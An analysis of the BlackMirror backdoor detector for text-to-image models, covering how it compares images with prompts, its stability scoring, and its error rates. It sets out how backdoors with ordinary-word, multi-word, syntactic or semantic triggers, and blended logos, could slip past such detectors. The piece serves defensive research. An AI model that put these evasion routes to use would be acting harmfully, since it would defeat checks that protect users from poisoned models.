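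For patches, the VLM answers a yes-or-no question about whether any region looks "visually inconsistent, pasted, or artificially inserted". The tester doesn't have to know what the patch shows or where it is. If the answer differs from the language model's record of the prompt, the detector counts a deviation.

This rule can make the two answers differ even when the diffusion model did exactly what the user wanted. If a user asks for a T-shirt with a logo, the image may show one printed neatly on the fabric. The language model should then record that the prompt included a logo, while the VLM should answer no because nothing looks pasted on.

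For styles, the VLM chooses from oil painting, watercolour, sketch, black-and-white, cyberpunk, pixel art and "none". The language model then decides whether this choice differs from the style named in the prompt.

Li and colleagues tested backdoors that impose a black-and-white, pixel-art or oil-painting style, all of which are on the list, so their results don't show what happens with an unlisted style such as anime or stained glass. The VLM might answer "none" and miss the backdoor, or choose the nearest option and detect the backdoor but misidentify its style. The supplement states that the method needs no prior knowledge of specific styles, but this is true only in that the tester doesn't need to know which of the six listed styles to expect.

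A tester could easily add styles to the list or let the VLM describe the style in its own words. Either change would give the VLM more chances to find a style in an ordinary photograph, and the published tests don't measure how many extra false alarms would result.

There is no separate question for a fixed image, because the object lists should already reveal it. This is roughly what each effect would look like for the dog in the umbrella, leaving aside incidental extras such as the tree:

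| Effect of the backdoor | Safe | New | Lost | Patch? | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced object | umbrella, road | cat | dog | no | none |
| Added patch | dog, umbrella, road | possibly the patch's content | nothing | yes | none |
| Changed style | dog, umbrella, road | nothing | nothing | no | black-and-white |
| Fixed picture of a hacker | nothing | person, computer | dog, umbrella, road | no | none |

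### Targets that resemble the request

When BadT2I replaces a motorbike with a bicycle, the error is as clear to a person as a cat in place of a dog. But the VLM may well label the bicycle a "bike", which in everyday English can also mean a motorbike. The synonym check's instructions are lenient, so the language model could easily accept "bike" as a match for "motorbike". The motorbike would then count as safe, and the second stage would have no replaced object to check.

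This is an inference from the wording of the instructions, since Li and colleagues don't report how often the check merged the two words. Such merging would help explain why *BlackMirror* caught only about half of these backdoors. The CLIP baseline caught only 16%, so the small difference in meaning also makes the swap hard to detect with a global score.

Stricter instructions would cause false alarms. If a user asked for "an animal" and got a dog, a check that didn't accept the dog as an animal would report that the animal was missing and a dog had been added. But a check that accepts specific instances of a general term will also miss an attack that turns every "car" into one particular make, because a car of that make is still a car.

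The questions cover objects, patches and style, but not number, colour, position or action, so the lists also omit these details. A backdoor that turned three dogs into two, or a red scarf into a green one, would leave the same names on both lists. Li and colleagues didn't test backdoors of this kind.

### Implants that fit the prompt

A prompt always leaves details open, and an attacker can choose those details without contradicting the prompt. *BlackMirror* looks for instruction-response deviations, which are mismatches between what the prompt asks for and what the image shows, but an attack that changes only unspecified details may produce none.

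*Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) describes backdoored models in which "burger", "coffee" and "drink" produce images with McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola branding. A Starbucks cup matches a prompt for coffee, so comparing the image with the prompt may not reveal the backdoor.

In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) examined backdoors triggered when two ordinary words appear in the same prompt. For example, one backdoor makes the professor in the image female when the prompt contains both "professor" and "cinematic". For each backdoor, they generated 6,000 images from 300 varied prompts and measured how often the intended feature appeared. They also used CLIPScore to measure how well the images still matched their prompts.

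| Trigger words | Feature | Frequency, backdoored | Frequency, clean | CLIPScore, backdoored | CLIPScore, clean |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 64.6% | 12.0% | 19.7 | 19.8 |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 68.8% | 43.9% | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| professor, cinematic | Woman | 68.5% | 8.6% | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 50.2% | 13.5% | 19.9 | 19.8 |
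| doctor, reading | Dark skin | 80.8% | 18.2% | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 47.4% | 6.9% | 19.9 | 19.9 |

The features became much more frequent, but CLIPScore never changed by more than 0.1. In one case it was higher for the backdoored model.

Object lists would presumably work better for some of these than for others. The top hat isn't in the prompt, so it could turn up in $O_{\text{new}}$, and the red tie might too. But a woman in a lecture hall matches "professor", and a list that mentions a wall doesn't normally give its colour.

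The main obstacle is knowing which feature to look for, rather than the VLM's ability to recognize it. When Naseh and colleagues asked another VLM, LLaVA, whether individual images contained the racial feature, its answers matched those of human judges for 97.6% of the images. For the added item, they matched for 90.4%. But Naseh and colleagues knew which features to ask about, while a tester who doesn't know the attacker's aim would have to guess from countless possibilities.

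A single image wouldn't show whether the model has a backdoor, even if the tester guessed correctly. A female professor is about eight times as likely from the backdoored model as from the clean one, because $68.5/8.6\approx8$. If the tester thought beforehand that the odds of a backdoor were 1 to 100, one such image would raise them to 8 to 100, or a probability of about 7%. An old Chinese person eating is only 1.6 times as likely from the backdoored model and would hardly change the odds. To detect these biases, the tester has to count how often they appear in many images and compare the count with that of a clean model, which a black-box tester may not have. *AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem separately, with a framework for detecting and reducing backdoored biases.

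In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) poisoned models so that a chosen logo appears in response to ordinary prompts, for example on a backpack. Strictly speaking, this isn't a backdoor, because nothing in the prompt activates it. At the highest level of poisoning, the logo appeared in 45.0% of images from a general-purpose model and 39.7% of images from one trained on tarot cards. The poisoned general-purpose model had an average CLIP score of 0.313, compared with 0.314 after training on clean data. When the word "backpack" was used as a trigger, the logo appeared in up to 78.5% of images.

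Such a logo blends into the object that carries it, so asking whether any region looks pasted on may miss it. Jang and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, to pick out manipulated pictures from the training set. Both easily detected pasted-on logos but rarely detected blended ones. GPT-4o rejected blended images about as often as it wrongly rejected untouched ones. It did better when it was shown several images together and could detect the repeated mark. This suggests that a tester should look for details that recur across images as well as compare each image with its prompt.

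### Mismatches that the judge invents

A comparison that relies on a VLM is also affected by the VLM's mistakes. The best-known is object hallucination, in which the VLM's output includes an object that isn't in the picture. In MirrorMatch, a hallucinated object that passes the vote goes directly into $O_{\text{new}}$.

Recent vision-language models (VLMs) still report objects that aren't in the image. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, asked five VLMs about objects that were missing from photographs but often occur in similar scenes. The models wrongly answered "yes" in 12.6% to 15.9% of cases. Qwen3-VL-8B, from the generation after *BlackMirror*'s judge, did so in 13.1%. A model with 14 billion parameters did slightly worse than its 8-billion counterpart. The questions target likely confusions, so the rate for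 arbitrary objects should be lower.

Hallucination appears somewhat less severe in open-ended descriptions, which are closer to MirrorMatch's object question. *CLOSE* (2026) examines the 440 hallucinations that a standard script counted in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions for 500 images. Some were the script's own errors, such as counting the colour orange as the fruit. Removing these left 313, and a blind check against the images found that many of those were misread words or objects that were in fact present. Confirmed hallucinations occurred in 54 of the 500 images, or about 11%.

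*BlackMirror*'s own judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, still had 163 counted hallucinations after the same clean-up, in captions about half as long. Shorter answers seem to contain fewer hallucinations, which is encouraging for MirrorMatch, since it limits each answer to 50 tokens, or a few dozen words at most.

However, these tests used mostly natural photographs, while the tester's images are all synthetic. *AIGCs Confuse AI Too* (2024) found that VLMs generally hallucinated more on synthetic images than on natural ones, and that they answered "yes" much less often. This tendency could make a judge overlook a real patch, although *BlackMirror*'s 96% recall for BadT2I's patch suggests that it was not a serious problem there. The models tested in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too* are also several generations old.

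Errors in the other direction put objects into $O_{\text{lost}}$. The VLM may not mention a small window in the background, or the image generator may have failed to draw it. The language model can also add to $O_{\text{lost}}$ by listing something that no picture can show. Its instructions are to list visible objects but also "elements or nouns", and one of the test prompts includes a scent. If the language model lists the scent, even a perfect picture will seem to lack an object.

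Li and colleagues say the method is currently limited by its reliance on a VLM, and they expect this limitation to shrink as VLMs improve. Better VLMs should make fewer mistakes about what is in the picture, but they will still report the trees that an image generator adds without being asked to, because those trees are in the picture.

### Services that rewrite the prompt

The comparison assumes that the tester knows which prompt the model received. On a hosted service, this may not be the prompt that the user typed. According to OpenAI's documentation for its image generation tool, a language model automatically revises the prompt before the image model uses it. In the documentation's example, the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt specifies that the otter wears the scarf, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the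 style is warm.

If a prompt rewriter adds a style the user didn't request, comparing the image with the user's prompt could show a deviation even though the image model followed the prompt it received. A riverbank added by the rewriter would likewise appear as a new object. Comparing the image with the revised prompt, which OpenAI returns along with the image, avoids this problem.

Other services differ in what they let the tester see or control:

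| Service | Can the user switch rewriting off? | Does the service return the rewritten prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 and 4 on Google Cloud | Yes, but it is on by default | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words |
| DALL-E 3 on Microsoft Azure | No | Yes |

The details come from Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* and Microsoft's documentation for DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model. Microsoft also warns that rewriting can turn the same request into a different prompt each time. A tester who repeats a request to DALL-E 3 may therefore be comparing images made from different prompts.

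Where both versions are available, it also makes sense to compare the user's prompt with the revised one. If the user asked for a dog and the revised prompt mentions a cat, the change happened before the request reached the image model. If both mention a dog and the picture shows a cat, the image model is suspect. The tester should also check the revised prompt's character codes, because a rewriter may drop a zero-width space, and a backdoor that depends on that character would then not activate. On Google's service, the tester can't make any of these checks for a prompt of 30 words or more unless the rewriter is off, and Google Cloud warns that switching it off may make the images follow the prompt less closely.

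## Repeating the request with varied prompts

Without its second stage, *BlackMirror* flags an average of 93% of clean requests across eight tests. Li and colleagues found that it flagged every clean request in seven of them and 44.4% in the eighth, which tested Rickrolling's target-prompt variant. The rate was as high in the patch and style tests as in most of the object tests because any of the three checks can flag a request, so a single unrequested object, such as a tree, is enough.

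*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) describes how image models add objects that are usually associated with the ones requested. They may add oranges to a bowl of apples, a rider to a horse, or pedestrians to a street with cars. MirrorMatch would list each of these additions as a new object.

Image models also omit requested objects without any attacker. In *GenEval*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) asked image models for photos of two objects, drawn at random from 80 everyday categories, and checked the results with an object detector. Stable Diffusion v1.5, the model in *BlackMirror*'s tests, drew both objects in only 38% of images, although it drew a single requested object in 97%. Ordinary prompts, such as a dog on a bed, should lose fewer objects, because many of the random pairs rarely occur together in real photographs and are therefore harder to draw.

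Newer models do much better. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making images match prompts more closely, describes the original GenEval test as "substantially saturated". Its audit shows that an automatic check can report objects as missing when they are present. GenEval's evaluator marked 227 of the method's images as wrong, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them met the requirements. But *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) reports that Ideogram 3.0 often did leave out a requested element entirely.

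*BlackMirror*'s second stage, MirrorVerify, tests whether a deviation reappears when the rest of the prompt changes (cross-prompt stability). If an attacker's trigger makes the model draw a cat, the cat should keep appearing as long as the trigger stays in the prompt. A tree that the model added by chance should be missing from some of the new pictures.

### Deleting objects that came out right

MirrorVerify varies the prompt by deleting some of the safe objects at random, a step Li and colleagues call pattern masking. For the dog in the umbrella, the safe objects are the umbrella and the road, so the variants might be "a dog sits on the road", "a dog sits in an opened umbrella" and "a dog sits".

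The deletions have to leave the trigger in place, or the backdoor will not activate. Li and colleagues argue that a correctly drawn object has nothing to do with the trigger, so deleting it from the prompt is harmless. This holds for the zero-width space, which is not an object and stays at the front of every variant. It also holds for EvilEdit's trigger "beautiful cat", because the picture shows a zebra, so the cat does not count as correctly drawn and the phrase stays whole. The argument fits some other triggers and prompts less well.

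A tester could also resend the same prompt and get a new picture, since the starting noise would change, but the word "road" would make a roadside tree more likely every time. Deleting "road" shows whether the tree appears without that influence. Shortening the prompt may also be safer than UFID's method of appending unrelated phrases, because a longer prompt can weaken the backdoor.

Short prompts don't allow many variants. With $k$ safe objects, there are $2^k-1$ ways to delete at least one of them, so the prompt with the umbrella and the road has three variants. MirrorVerify generates five images by default, so some variants must repeat. A repeated variant still produces a different picture, but it tests only the effect of changing the noise.

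### From yes or no to a stability score

The tester now has $N$ new images and a list of suspicious objects. In the example of the dog in the umbrella, the list contains two new objects (the cat and the tree) and one lost object (the dog). The tester gives the VLM each image with a question such as "Does this image contain a cat?" and tells it to answer only yes or no.

MirrorVerify does not use the bare answer, and it does not ask the VLM to rate its own confidence. It reads the VLM's logits, the raw scores from which a language model calculates how likely each possible next word is. The logits for "yes" and "no" give the probability that object $o$ is in image $i$:

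$$s^{(i)}(o)=\frac{\exp(l^{(i)}_{\text{yes}})}{\exp(l^{(i)}_{\text{yes}})+\exp(l^{(i)}_{\text{no}})}$$

The probability of "yes" depends only on the difference between the two logits. If they are equal, the probability is 0.5. If the "yes" logit is higher by 2.2, the probability is 0.9. A difference of 4.6 gives 0.99, and 6.9 gives 0.999.

These logits come from the tester's own VLM. The image model still returns only images, so the method remains black-box. The tester needs a VLM that exposes its logits, such as an openly released model they run themselves, because a hosted one may return only text.

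For a new object, the stability score is the average probability that the object is present:

$$s_{\text{new}}(o)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s^{(i)}(o)$$

For a lost object, it is the average probability that the object is absent:

$$s_{\text{lost}}(o)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-s^{(i)}(o)\big)$$

A high score therefore means the same thing in both cases: the deviation from the original prompt keeps recurring. MirrorVerify then takes the highest score on the list,

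$$s_{\text{final}}=\max\Big\{\max_{o\in O_{\text{new}}}s_{\text{new}}(o),\ \max_{o\in O_{\text{lost}}}s_{\text{lost}}(o)\Big\},$$

and flags the request if $s_{\text{final}}$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$, which is 0.999 by default.

### One request, five images

Suppose the five new images give the following invented probabilities. The last column shows the probability that the dog is absent.

| Image | Deleted from the prompt | Cat present | Tree present | Dog absent |
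|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | umbrella | 0.9998 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 |
| 2 | road | 0.9996 | 0.0200 | 0.9970 |
| 3 | umbrella | 0.9999 | 0.9700 | 0.9994 |
| 4 | umbrella and road | 0.9995 | 0.0050 | 0.9900 |
| 5 | road | 0.9997 | 0.0100 | 0.9996 |
| Average | | 0.9997 | 0.4008 | 0.9970 |

The cat appears in every image. The tree appears only when the road is still in the prompt, so its average falls to 0.40. The cat has the highest of the three scores, 0.9997, which exceeds the threshold of 0.999, so MirrorVerify flags the request. The tester also learns that the cat caused the alarm.

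The missing dog alone would not have raised the alarm, because the average probability of absence across the five images is 0.9970, which is below the threshold. This is despite each probability being at least 0.99 and a person being able to see that none of the images contains a dog. The VLM may have given a slightly lower probability for image 4 because the animal was small or partly hidden.

MirrorVerify takes the maximum because an object-replacement backdoor may change only one thing in the picture. In this example, averaging over all three suspicious objects would give 0.799, because the harmless tree would dilute the evidence from the cat.

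### How strict the default threshold is

The average of five probabilities exceeds 0.999 only if their shortfalls from 1 add up to less than 0.005. A single image at 0.99 falls short by 0.01, so even if the other four were exactly 1, the average would be only 0.998 and the object would fail the test. Each image needs a probability above 0.995, which corresponds to a lead of about 5.3 for the right answer, and the five can't all be near that limit.

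In practice, the average reaches the threshold only when the object is obvious in every image. A cat that is obvious in four images and missing from the fifth scores about 0.8, far below the threshold.

Repeating the request may work less well for backdoors that sometimes fail. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor produced a cat for 65.8% of triggered prompts. If each new image independently had that chance, all five would contain a cat only 12% of the time ($0.658^5\approx0.12$). *BlackMirror* still caught about 91% of the dog-to-cat cases in which the backdoor worked the first time. The backdoor may have been more reliable in this test, or its success may depend heavily on the prompt, so that it tends to work again on requests where it worked once.

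Some of these alarms may also have had the wrong cause. The rule flags a request if any suspicious object is stable, so a tree present in all five images would raise the alarm even if the cat did not reappear. The request would still count as detected in the recall figure.

This strictness helps rule out harmless additions. Suppose an object appears in half of all images, independently in each, and the VLM always recognises it with near certainty. It passes the test 50% of the time with one new image but only 3.1% of the time with five. An object that appears in 80% of images still passes 33% of the time with five, and one that always accompanies the subject passes however many images the tester generates.

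### A simpler rule for patches and styles

For patches and styles, MirrorVerify doesn't apply the 0.999 threshold. According to the *BlackMirror* supplement, a deviation counts as consistent if the "yes" logit is higher than the "no" logit, which is the same as a probability above 0.5.

MirrorVerify uses the same question as MirrorMatch to check for patches, but to check for styles it names the suspected style and asks whether the image has it. Both checks reuse the images generated for the object check, so they need no further requests to the image model.

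The supplement illustrates the process with a confidence of 0.873 for a patch and 0.919 for a black-and-white style. Both are well below the threshold for objects but easily pass the one used here. A lower threshold makes some sense for patches, because judging whether something looks "visually inconsistent" is more subjective than judging whether an image contains a cat, which is usually clear.

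Li and colleagues don't specify how they combine the answers from several images under this rule, and the choice could change the verdict. If the VLM answers yes for three images out of five, a majority vote confirms the patch, but requiring a unanimous yes rejects it. Averaging the VLM's probabilities could confirm or reject the patch, depending on their values. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose how to combine the answers and measure the false positive rate of that choice separately.

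### How many images to generate

Li and colleagues varied the number of new images $N$ from one to five in four of their tests. This table gives the false positive rates, with the rate without MirrorVerify for comparison:

| Backdoor | No verification | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ | $N=4$ | $N=5$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed picture | 100% | 56.3% | 50.0% | 34.4% | 31.3% | 28.1% |
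| BadT2I, dog to cat | 100% | 25.0% | 21.4% | 17.9% | 17.9% | 14.3% |
| BadT2I, patch | 100% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white attribute | 100% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 24.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

In every test, the first new image produced the largest improvement. It cut the false positive rate from 100% to between 20% and 56%, although the main paper claims that a single generation can't distinguish stable deviations from occasional noise. Part of that improvement may be unrelated to stability. MirrorMatch accepts an object that the VLM lists in three answers out of five, while MirrorVerify requires near certainty, so it rejects doubtful objects even if the new image is much like the old one.

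Generating more images helped most with VillanDiffusion, where the false positive rate halved between $N=1$ and $N=5$. For BadT2I's patch, going beyond three images brought no further benefit, and extra images did not help with the Rickrolling style attack. The clean requests that were still flagged must have contained deviations that persisted across images, or that the VLM reported each time, and generating more images cannot remove such errors.

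These differences rest on few cases. Li and colleagues describe 200 prompts per combination of attack and target, but every percentage in this comparison is consistent with a test of only 50 cases. For VillanDiffusion, the published rates exactly match 18 of 32 clean requests flagged at $N=1$ and 9 of 32 at $N=5$. Counts from 200 cases would also fit, but only if every count happened to be a multiple of four. With 50 cases, the rise to 24% for the Rickrolling style at $N=3$ would be one extra false alarm among 25 clean requests, and the improvement for dog to cat would be a drop from seven false alarms to four.

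The extra images cost little recall. It stayed at 100% for VillanDiffusion and the Rickrolling style and at 96% for the patch. For dog to cat, it fell from 95.5% with one image to 90.9% with two or more, which would be one additional miss among 22 working backdoors. (The supplement prints 90.01% for five images, but the F1 beside it requires 90.91%.)

Li and colleagues chose five images because they found that the gains level off beyond that number. For VillanDiffusion and dog to cat, the rate was still falling between four and five images, so testers might gain a little by generating more.

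A tester could also generate fewer images by making them one at a time. In the object check, each image can only add to the total shortfall, so once it reaches 0.005, no later image can bring the object back above the threshold. If the first new picture of a dog on a road has no tree, for example, the tree is cleared. The object check can stop when every suspicious object has been cleared, and the verdict will be the same as with five images. Judging by the rates for $N=1$, most clean requests in three of the four tests would need only one or two images. The patch and style checks could stop early only under a suitable rule for combining their answers.

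### Voting, errors and time

MirrorMatch's majority vote shortens the list of suspicious objects, and a shorter list causes fewer false alarms. MirrorVerify takes the maximum, so each harmless object is another chance for a wrong verdict. Consider again objects that appear in half of all images, each independently. With three of them on the list, the chance that at least one appears in all five images is

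$$1-(1-0.5^5)^3\approx9\%.$$

With six, it is about 17%. This helps explain the drop of about 5% in the false positive rate that voting brought.

Li and colleagues report an average of 3.14 suspicious items per request after voting, ranging from 2.36 for style attacks to 3.80 for patches. Checking 3.14 items in each of five images takes about 16 yes-or-no answers from the VLM. Each answer is short, but together they take noticeable time, which is why voting saves four seconds.

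With voting, *BlackMirror* averaged 25.5 seconds per request on two RTX 3090 graphics cards, about 6% longer than UFID. The patch test, which had the most items to check, was the slowest at 28.9 seconds. Both methods spend most of their time generating images. UFID also compares every pair of images, which takes almost no time once the embeddings exist, because five images form only ten pairs, though Li and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows quadratically.

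A hosted service may also charge for each extra image. Screening one request with five variants then means paying for six images to deliver one, unless the tester stops early.

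## When varying the prompt misleads the tester

MirrorVerify, the stability check in *BlackMirror*, assumes that the shortened prompts keep the trigger and that harmless mismatches disappear. If the prompts lose the trigger, the backdoor stays dormant and the tester clears a backdoored request. If harmless mismatches persist, the tester flags a clean request.

### An ordinary word as the trigger

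Suppose an attacker has trained a model to add a small logo whenever the prompt contains the word "dog". A user enters "A dog sleeps on a bed near the window" and gets that scene with a logo in the corner. MirrorMatch, the first stage, reports the logo as a patch and lists the dog, the bed and the window as safe objects. MirrorVerify can therefore delete any of the three, including the trigger, "dog".

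| Deleted | Objects left in the prompt | Logo in the new image? |
|---|---|---|
| dog | bed, window | no |
| bed | dog, window | yes |
| window | dog, bed | yes |
| dog, bed | window | no |
| dog, window | bed | no |
| bed, window | dog | yes |
| all three | none | no |

Four of the seven possible deletions remove the trigger. If MirrorVerify chooses uniformly at random among the seven, all five new prompts keep "dog" only 1.4% of the time ($(3/7)^5\approx0.014$). A rule that requires a patch in every image would almost always judge this request clean. A majority rule would confirm the patch about 37% of the time.

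This case is invented, and the published tests don't include one like it. According to the supplement to *BlackMirror*, the patch backdoor used a zero-width space as its trigger, and the style backdoors used either that character or "ô". Neither character names an object the model could draw.

An odd character can still be part of an object's name. The supplement's example prompts for Rickrolling include a "canôe" on a lake and a broken "windôw". If the model with the style backdoor draws the canoe properly but in black and white, the canoe counts as safe, and deleting its name also deletes the trigger. Yet *BlackMirror* caught every working case of this backdoor, with either one new image or five. Perhaps the deletions rarely hit these words, or the language model listed "canoe" with a plain "o", so the program found no matching word to delete.

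The VillanDiffusion tests raise a similar question. In these tests, the trigger "latte" produces a fixed picture of a hacker, and "kitty" produces a fixed picture of a cat. The hacker picture contains no coffee, so "latte" counts as lost and stays in the prompt. But the cat picture matches "kitty", so "kitty" should count as a safe object. It would often be the only one, and every shortened prompt would then lack the trigger. *BlackMirror* nevertheless caught 96% of the working backdoors in its second VillanDiffusion test, which presumably used "kitty". Some unrelated mismatch could have caused those detections, but it would probably have affected clean requests too, and the detector flagged only 8% of them. It seems more likely that the program somehow left "kitty" in the prompt.

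### Triggers made of several words, a sentence structure or a meaning

Some triggers consist of two ordinary words. In *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2024), another version of the paper by Naseh and colleagues, the training data also includes clean examples with only one of the two words, so the model should behave normally unless both are present. Cai and colleagues used this method to build 17 poisoned models for testing their defence. Some of the backdoors insert product placement, such as Nike T-shirts.

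Pattern masking can easily separate such a pair. Suppose "president" and "writing" together add a red tie, and the prompt is "A president writing at a desk beside a lamp". Because the picture shows a president, MirrorVerify counts that word as safe and may delete it. Variants without the word rarely show the tie, so there is no alarm. Even if every variant kept both words, the tie might not appear every time. Naseh and colleagues found their bald president with a red tie in 64.6% of images, and at that rate five independent images would all show him only 11% of the time.

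Other phrases, such as "I love diffusion", one of the triggers for BadT2I's patch, should remain after masking because they name nothing that a picture can show. In the first version of this backdoor, the patch also appeared when a prompt contained only some of the words. Zhai and colleagues then trained the model to require the complete phrase. The first version would be easier to detect because it affects more prompts and still works after a tester removes part of the trigger.

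A trigger based on sentence structure is much more fragile. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, use a rare sequence of parts of speech as the trigger. In their example, "His dog in the yard barked at the man" produces a picture of the Eiffel Tower at midnight, but adding, deleting or reordering words returns the output to normal. They chose this kind of trigger partly to defeat detectors that vary the prompt.

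UFID, which appends phrases to the prompt and looks for unusually similar images, performs worse than guessing against this attack. Zhang and colleagues report that it flagged 0.75% of triggered requests, compared with 15.42% of requests to an unpoisoned model. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an AUC of 0.137, where guessing would give 0.5. The images from triggered requests must therefore have been less similar to one another than those from clean requests.

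A plausible explanation is that UFID's batch includes the image from the original prompt, which would show the Eiffel Tower, while the appended phrases switch the trigger off and produce ordinary pictures of a dog. The one odd picture lowers the average similarity. A detector that flagged unusually low similarity would have had an AUC of 0.863 in the same test, but it would miss the fixed-image backdoors that UFID detects well. The effect also varies between tests. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that UFID detected 25.7% of cases of the same attack. The attack succeeded 66.2% of the time in that test, compared with 97.5% in the original paper.

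MirrorVerify might do better in this example because the Eiffel Tower happens to replace everything the user asked for. That leaves no safe objects to delete, so the prompt keeps its structure. If the attacker's target left the man or the yard in the picture, MirrorVerify could delete "man" or "yard" from the prompt and deactivate the backdoor.

Triggers can also depend on what a prompt means, and *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that such triggers cut the detection rates of three existing detectors to between 2% and 25.8%. *BlackMirror* was not among the three. Masking would probably also work poorly on these triggers, because deleting an object can remove part of the meaning that activates the backdoor. When prompts lacked one element of the trigger's meaning, the backdoor activated in 3% to 17.8% of cases on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and in up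 to 37.8% on the larger SDXL model.

### Prompts with nothing to delete

One prompt in *BlackMirror*'s supplement is "A dog rests" with a zero-width space in front, for which the poisoned model draws a cat. The dog is the only object in the prompt and is missing from the picture, so no safe object remains. The same happens with any fixed image that contains nothing the user requested. *BlackMirror* doesn't specify what MirrorVerify should do in this case, so users of the method would need to check how the published code handles it.

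A reasonable solution is to send the same prompt again and let the starting noise vary. This preserves any trigger in the prompt, even if the trigger is a sentence structure. It also preserves any words that encourage the model to add something harmless, so a mismatch that persists is weaker evidence of a backdoor.

A clean request with one object has the opposite problem. Suppose an unpoisoned model draws the resting dog correctly but adds grass. The tester can only delete the dog, which leaves a prompt without a subject, and the new images may have nothing in common with the first ones. The grass will probably disappear, but so would a logo tied to the word "dog", so its disappearance is little evidence that the request is clean.

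### Harmless habits that persist

Some models may add the same thing to a scene almost every time. Suppose a user asks for "A chef chops onions in a kitchen", and the model always draws a window in a kitchen, so the window counts as a new object. If MirrorVerify deletes "kitchen", the prompt still describes a chef chopping onions, and the model may well draw a kitchen with a window. Alternatively, the VLM might list a stove and a sink but not the kitchen itself, in which case the kitchen counts as lost and MirrorVerify never deletes it. Either way, the window could appear in all five images and make an unpoisoned model look backdoored.

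Several measurements suggest that image models have tendencies this strong. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) examined 720,000 images from 12 models, using a language model to list ways a concept could vary, such as the shape of a cookie, and a question-answering system to record what each image showed. All the models produced limited variety, and in one case 98% of the cookies were round. The stronger models produced less variety than the weaker ones.

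A habit that shows up in 98% of images would appear in all of five independent images about 90% of the time ($0.98^5\approx0.90$). Round cookies would not trigger *BlackMirror*, because it lists objects and not their shapes. But an extra object that appeared equally often would usually pass *BlackMirror*'s stability check, if the VLM recognised it with enough confidence.

*DIMCIM* (2025), a framework for measuring such defaults, found that models can easily draw some uncommon attributes when the prompt names them but rarely do so otherwise. It also compared a model's images of bowls and birds with its training images. Attributes that were common in the training images tended to be common in the output, with some exceptions. An attacker who poisons the training data exploits the same process, so a tester can't tell from an attribute's frequency in the output whether an attacker or an ordinary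 collection of photographs caused it.

The first of these findings suggests a further check, which is to ask explicitly for something other than what the model keeps drawing. A default fills in something the prompt leaves open, so it should often give way to an explicit request. If a user asks for a kitchen with four bare walls, for example, an ordinary model should often leave out the window. A backdoor that turns dogs into cats overrides an explicit request for a dog. The check is untested as a way of detecting backdoors, and it would produce some errors, since *DIMCIM* also identified attributes, such as "open" and "closed", that a model could draw by default but not when asked.

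Unfamiliar words can also produce stable images. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes recurring motifs that appear when a prompt contains something outside the model's training data. Each model version has its own set. A user who types an invented name could therefore get one of these motifs instead of what they requested, much as a trigger word such as "mignneko" produces an attacker's fixed picture. According to the paper, such images are rare overall and should become rarer as models improve, but they are more likely with vague prompts. This complicates MirrorVerify, because deleting objects from a prompt makes it vaguer.

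Missing objects can be just as persistent. MirrorVerify deletes only safe objects, so if the language model lists the scent in one of the VillanDiffusion test prompts as an object, MirrorVerify never deletes it. The scent is then missing from every new image and looks like a stable deviation. This may help explain why the main VillanDiffusion test had the highest false positive rate in *BlackMirror*'s main results. A tester can avoid some of these false alarms by removing anything invisible from the list before comparing it with the image.

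### Backdoors that work only sometimes

Even when the trigger stays in the prompt, the backdoor may fail in some of the new images, but *BlackMirror*'s default threshold for objects effectively requires the target to appear in all five. If the backdoor works in each image independently with probability $p$, the target appears in all five with probability $p^5$, which is 59% for $p=0.9$ and 33% for $p=0.8$.

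The next table applies this formula to success rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for older attacks. It compares the results with the share of working backdoors that *BlackMirror* detected in its main object-replacement and fixed-image tests.

| Attack | Success rate | All five images, if independent | Recall of *BlackMirror* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VillanDiffusion | 99.5% | 98% | 100% |
| Rickrolling | 97.25% | 87% | 100% |
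| EvilEdit | 75.75% | 25% | 85.7% |
| BadT2I | 65.5% | 12% | 91% |

The detector did far better on EvilEdit than the formula predicts, as it did on BadT2I. Part of the gap may come from differences between the tests. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, for example, EvilEdit succeeded every time and BadT2I only 53.6% of the time. The rest may come from success rates that vary between prompts.

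Suppose a backdoor always works for half of the prompts and works half of the time for the rest. Its average success rate is 75%. Among requests where it worked in the first image, it will also work in the next five about 68% of the time:

$$\frac{\tfrac12(1^6+0.5^6)}{0.75}\approx0.68$$

If the backdoor worked 75% of the time for every prompt, the figure would be only 24%. A published average is therefore a poor guide to how many cases the stability check will miss. The tester would need the success rate for each prompt, measured over repeated images.

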